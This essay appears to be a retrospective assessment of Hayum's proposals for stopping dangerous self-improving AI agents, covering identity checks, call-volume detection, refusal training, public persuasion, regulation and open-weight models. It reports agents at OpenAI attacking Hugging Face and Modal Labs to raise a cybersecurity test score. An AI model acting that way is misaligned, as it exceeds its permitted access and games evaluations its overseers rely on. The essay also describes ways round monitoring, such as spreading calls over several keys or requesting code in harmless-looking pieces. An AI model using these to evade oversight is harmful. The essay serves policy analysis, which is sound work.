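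Hayum expected an outcry but thought people would accept such rules because they wanted the models so badly. He was mostly right. In *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one person complained about handing over "even more biometric data to be auctioned off" if a partner went bankrupt, and another canceled a recurring payment. But people who are content with a rule rarely post about it, and OpenAI has kept the checks for more than a year and a half.

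Hayum's most intrusive suggestion was to track customers' "relevant attitudes and beliefs" about AI, which neither company requests on its verification page. This was probably his worst idea. A questionnaire would catch only honest people, since anyone planning harm could give the expected answers. To do better, OpenAI would have to read what its customers had written elsewhere and keep a file of their opinions, which a hacker could steal or a court could demand. Customers might then avoid criticizing the company. Opinions are also a poor guide to conduct. For example, Toran Bruce Richards's views on empathy with AGI troubled Hayum, but Richards had published Auto-GPT with a warning about its continuous mode.

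The company doesn't ask for customers' code on the verification pages either, and would learn less from it than Hayum supposed. The program around an agent can be short and look harmless, while the goal usually appears in the prompts, which the company receives anyway. Scanning the code would mainly help the company see what happens outside those prompts, such as when a program splits a job between models from different companies.

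OpenAI has closed one obvious way around an identity check. Since 20 November 2026, it has required services to get its approval before they pass on direct access to its models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026). Ordinary apps that use a model for their own features don't need approval, so most people who build agents can still start without anyone reviewing their work.

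### Spotting agents as they run

Hayum's third proposal was to detect agents that were already running. A program that prompts GPT-4 in a loop makes far more calls than a person typing, so he thought a sudden rise in calls should be a clear sign of an agent. People could spread the calls over several API keys, but a limit of one key per person would prevent that. He also suggested searching forums, GitHub and Twitter, where hobbyists liked to show off their work, and training other AI systems to recognize agents. He said he was "quite uncertain" about the best method.

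Heavy use no longer makes a customer stand out. OpenAI's developer documentation, published alongside its *Changelog*, has standard guides to running several agents together and running tasks in the background. The company also sells always-on agents called dots, which have their own computers and pursue goals their owners set, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). If one heavy user in 10,000 intended harm, an alarm based on volume of use would flag 9,999 ordinary customers along with that one. It would also miss anyone who needed only a few calls to do damage.

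Investigators look instead at what people are doing with the models. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* described a group of banned ChatGPT accounts that had promoted a supposed expert community based in Israel. The investigation started with AI-generated social media posts and led to a website of copied and misattributed academic work, an index favorable to Russia, and efforts to hide where the operators came from. The offense was deception, regardless of the number of calls. Hayum's suggestion to watch public posts has held up better than his call counter, although he had in mind hobbyists who advertised their work, not operators who concealed it.

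Dots come with a separate check before they act, which is closer to what he wanted from detection. He had pointed out that a company could ban an account after minor trouble, but if the stakes were high, it might find the agent too late. He therefore thought checking code in advance would be much more effective.

He also wondered whether enough alarming examples would worry influential people. An incident did so in 2026, when agents at OpenAI attacked the AI companies Hugging Face and Modal Labs to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The attacks are a far clearer case of harmful instrumental behavior than the web plugin in Hayum's post. But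 the agents belonged to a leading lab, so checks on outside customers would not have stopped them.

### Teaching models to refuse

The fourth proposal was to train a model to notice when someone was using it to build a dangerous self-improving agent. The model would refuse to answer, and the company could flag or ban the account. Hayum thought this shouldn't be very difficult, given the success of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favors the ones they prefer. His main worry was the cost, because raters would need to know a lot about AI and coding to tell whether code was dangerous.

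Even expert raters would have trouble with this. A loop that fixes bugs and a loop that breaks into computers can share nearly all their code and differ only in a goal typed in later. A user can also ask for the program one harmless-looking piece at a time. A model that refused all such requests would turn away developers who build agents for ordinary work.

Companies have therefore restricted harmful purposes, not how programs are designed. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) banned uses of its services including weapons development, terrorism, harassment and illicit activities. In *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 2026, OpenAI promises users as much freedom as safety allows and warns that people who get around the safeguards may lose access. This penalty resembles the bans Hayum proposed, but it applies to harmful conduct in general.

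A LessWrong commenter suggested instead putting a smaller model on top of the main one to enforce safety rules. Misuse classifiers do roughly this, and their advantage over refusals is that a company can improve them without retraining the main model. But Anthropic was still holding back new models in November 2026 because its classifiers weren't good enough, so Hayum was too optimistic about how easily a company could teach software to recognize danger.

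### Changing people's minds

Hayum's fifth proposal was better public discussion of AGI. If people understood the risks and stopped thinking of AI systems as human, some might decide it was wrong to build dangerous agents. He doubted this would be enough, since public opinion is hard to change and no long-term plan should depend on people choosing to be careful. It is still the one he is known to have worked on himself, through WAISI and his appearance on PBS.

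Opinion has since shifted considerably, but mostly among other people and often for other reasons. Johnson described the November 2026 midterm elections as shaped in part by a broad voter backlash against AI, data centers and Silicon Valley's influence. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei considered opposition to data centers largely an outlet for economic worries. Voters who fear for their jobs may support strict rules without having a view on whether agents seek power.

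Persuasion may work better on the few companies that build the strongest models. Some OpenAI researchers signed a petition to slow development, and one of them, Leo Gao, compared the coming intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that applicants may praise a practice just to seem like a good fit. Neither petitions nor recruitment would reach a hobbyist working alone, the case Hayum had in mind.

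### Government oversight

Hayum put a massive government oversight program last. He thought it was politically unpopular and likely to produce a world that many people, including him, would rather avoid. He was willing to explore it if nothing else would work, but urged against making it the only option.

The US government took its first large step in June 2026, when President Trump signed an order creating a framework for vetting the most advanced models for up to 30 days before public release. Participation was officially voluntary, but that same month Anthropic took two new models offline to comply with a directive that barred foreign nationals from using them, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to partners the administration had approved. OpenAI said this should not become "the long-term default" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during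 cybersecurity review*). The Stanford security expert Alex Stamos said almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the action against Anthropic. For a few weeks, the government achieved something close to Hayum's first proposal through his sixth, and the dispute over its reasons justifies some of his unease.

State laws require less, and the reporting deadlines in California and New York don't prevent a release. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027 with a 72-hour reporting deadline and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

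Three major bills in Congress would go further, though none was law as of 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Amodei wants mandatory testing too, and would block the training or deployment of models whose safety had not kept up with their abilities, according to Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026).

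These measures are narrower than the program Hayum dreaded because they regulate a few large developers, not ordinary users. They therefore affect careless hobbyists only through the models available to them.

### Once anyone can download the model

Hayum warned that open-weight models would weaken his proposals, and this is now their most serious limit. The first four mostly depend on a company controlling access to the model. Someone who runs a downloaded model needs no account, so nobody checks their ID or counts their calls. The model may still refuse some requests, but the user can train it not to. Developers know that running a model locally is an option. When ChatGPT began asking some users for face scans in June 2026, one commenter proposed switching to a local model at once, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？* (2026).

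Withholding a model still works while it is stronger than any model people can download. But open-weight models now catch up within months, so withholding one gains less time than it did in 2023. A few months could be valuable if defenders used them to fix the weaknesses that a new model can find.

Searching public posts and persuading people are still possible no matter which model an agent runs on, though Hayum had little confidence in either. Governments also keep some power if they act early. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that the release of an unsafe model should be "blocked or reversed." A regulator can block the release of downloadable weights but can't recall copies people already have.

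American regulators also have no direct control over the Chinese companies that publish the best open-weight models. Hayum hoped that OpenAI might shock everyone, "including China," into slowing down if it refused to release GPT-5. OpenAI released it, so the idea was never tested. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, proposes a larger step, partly for a similar reason. He wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious, and then negotiations on an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable," in part because an authoritarian state might then build the most powerful AI first.
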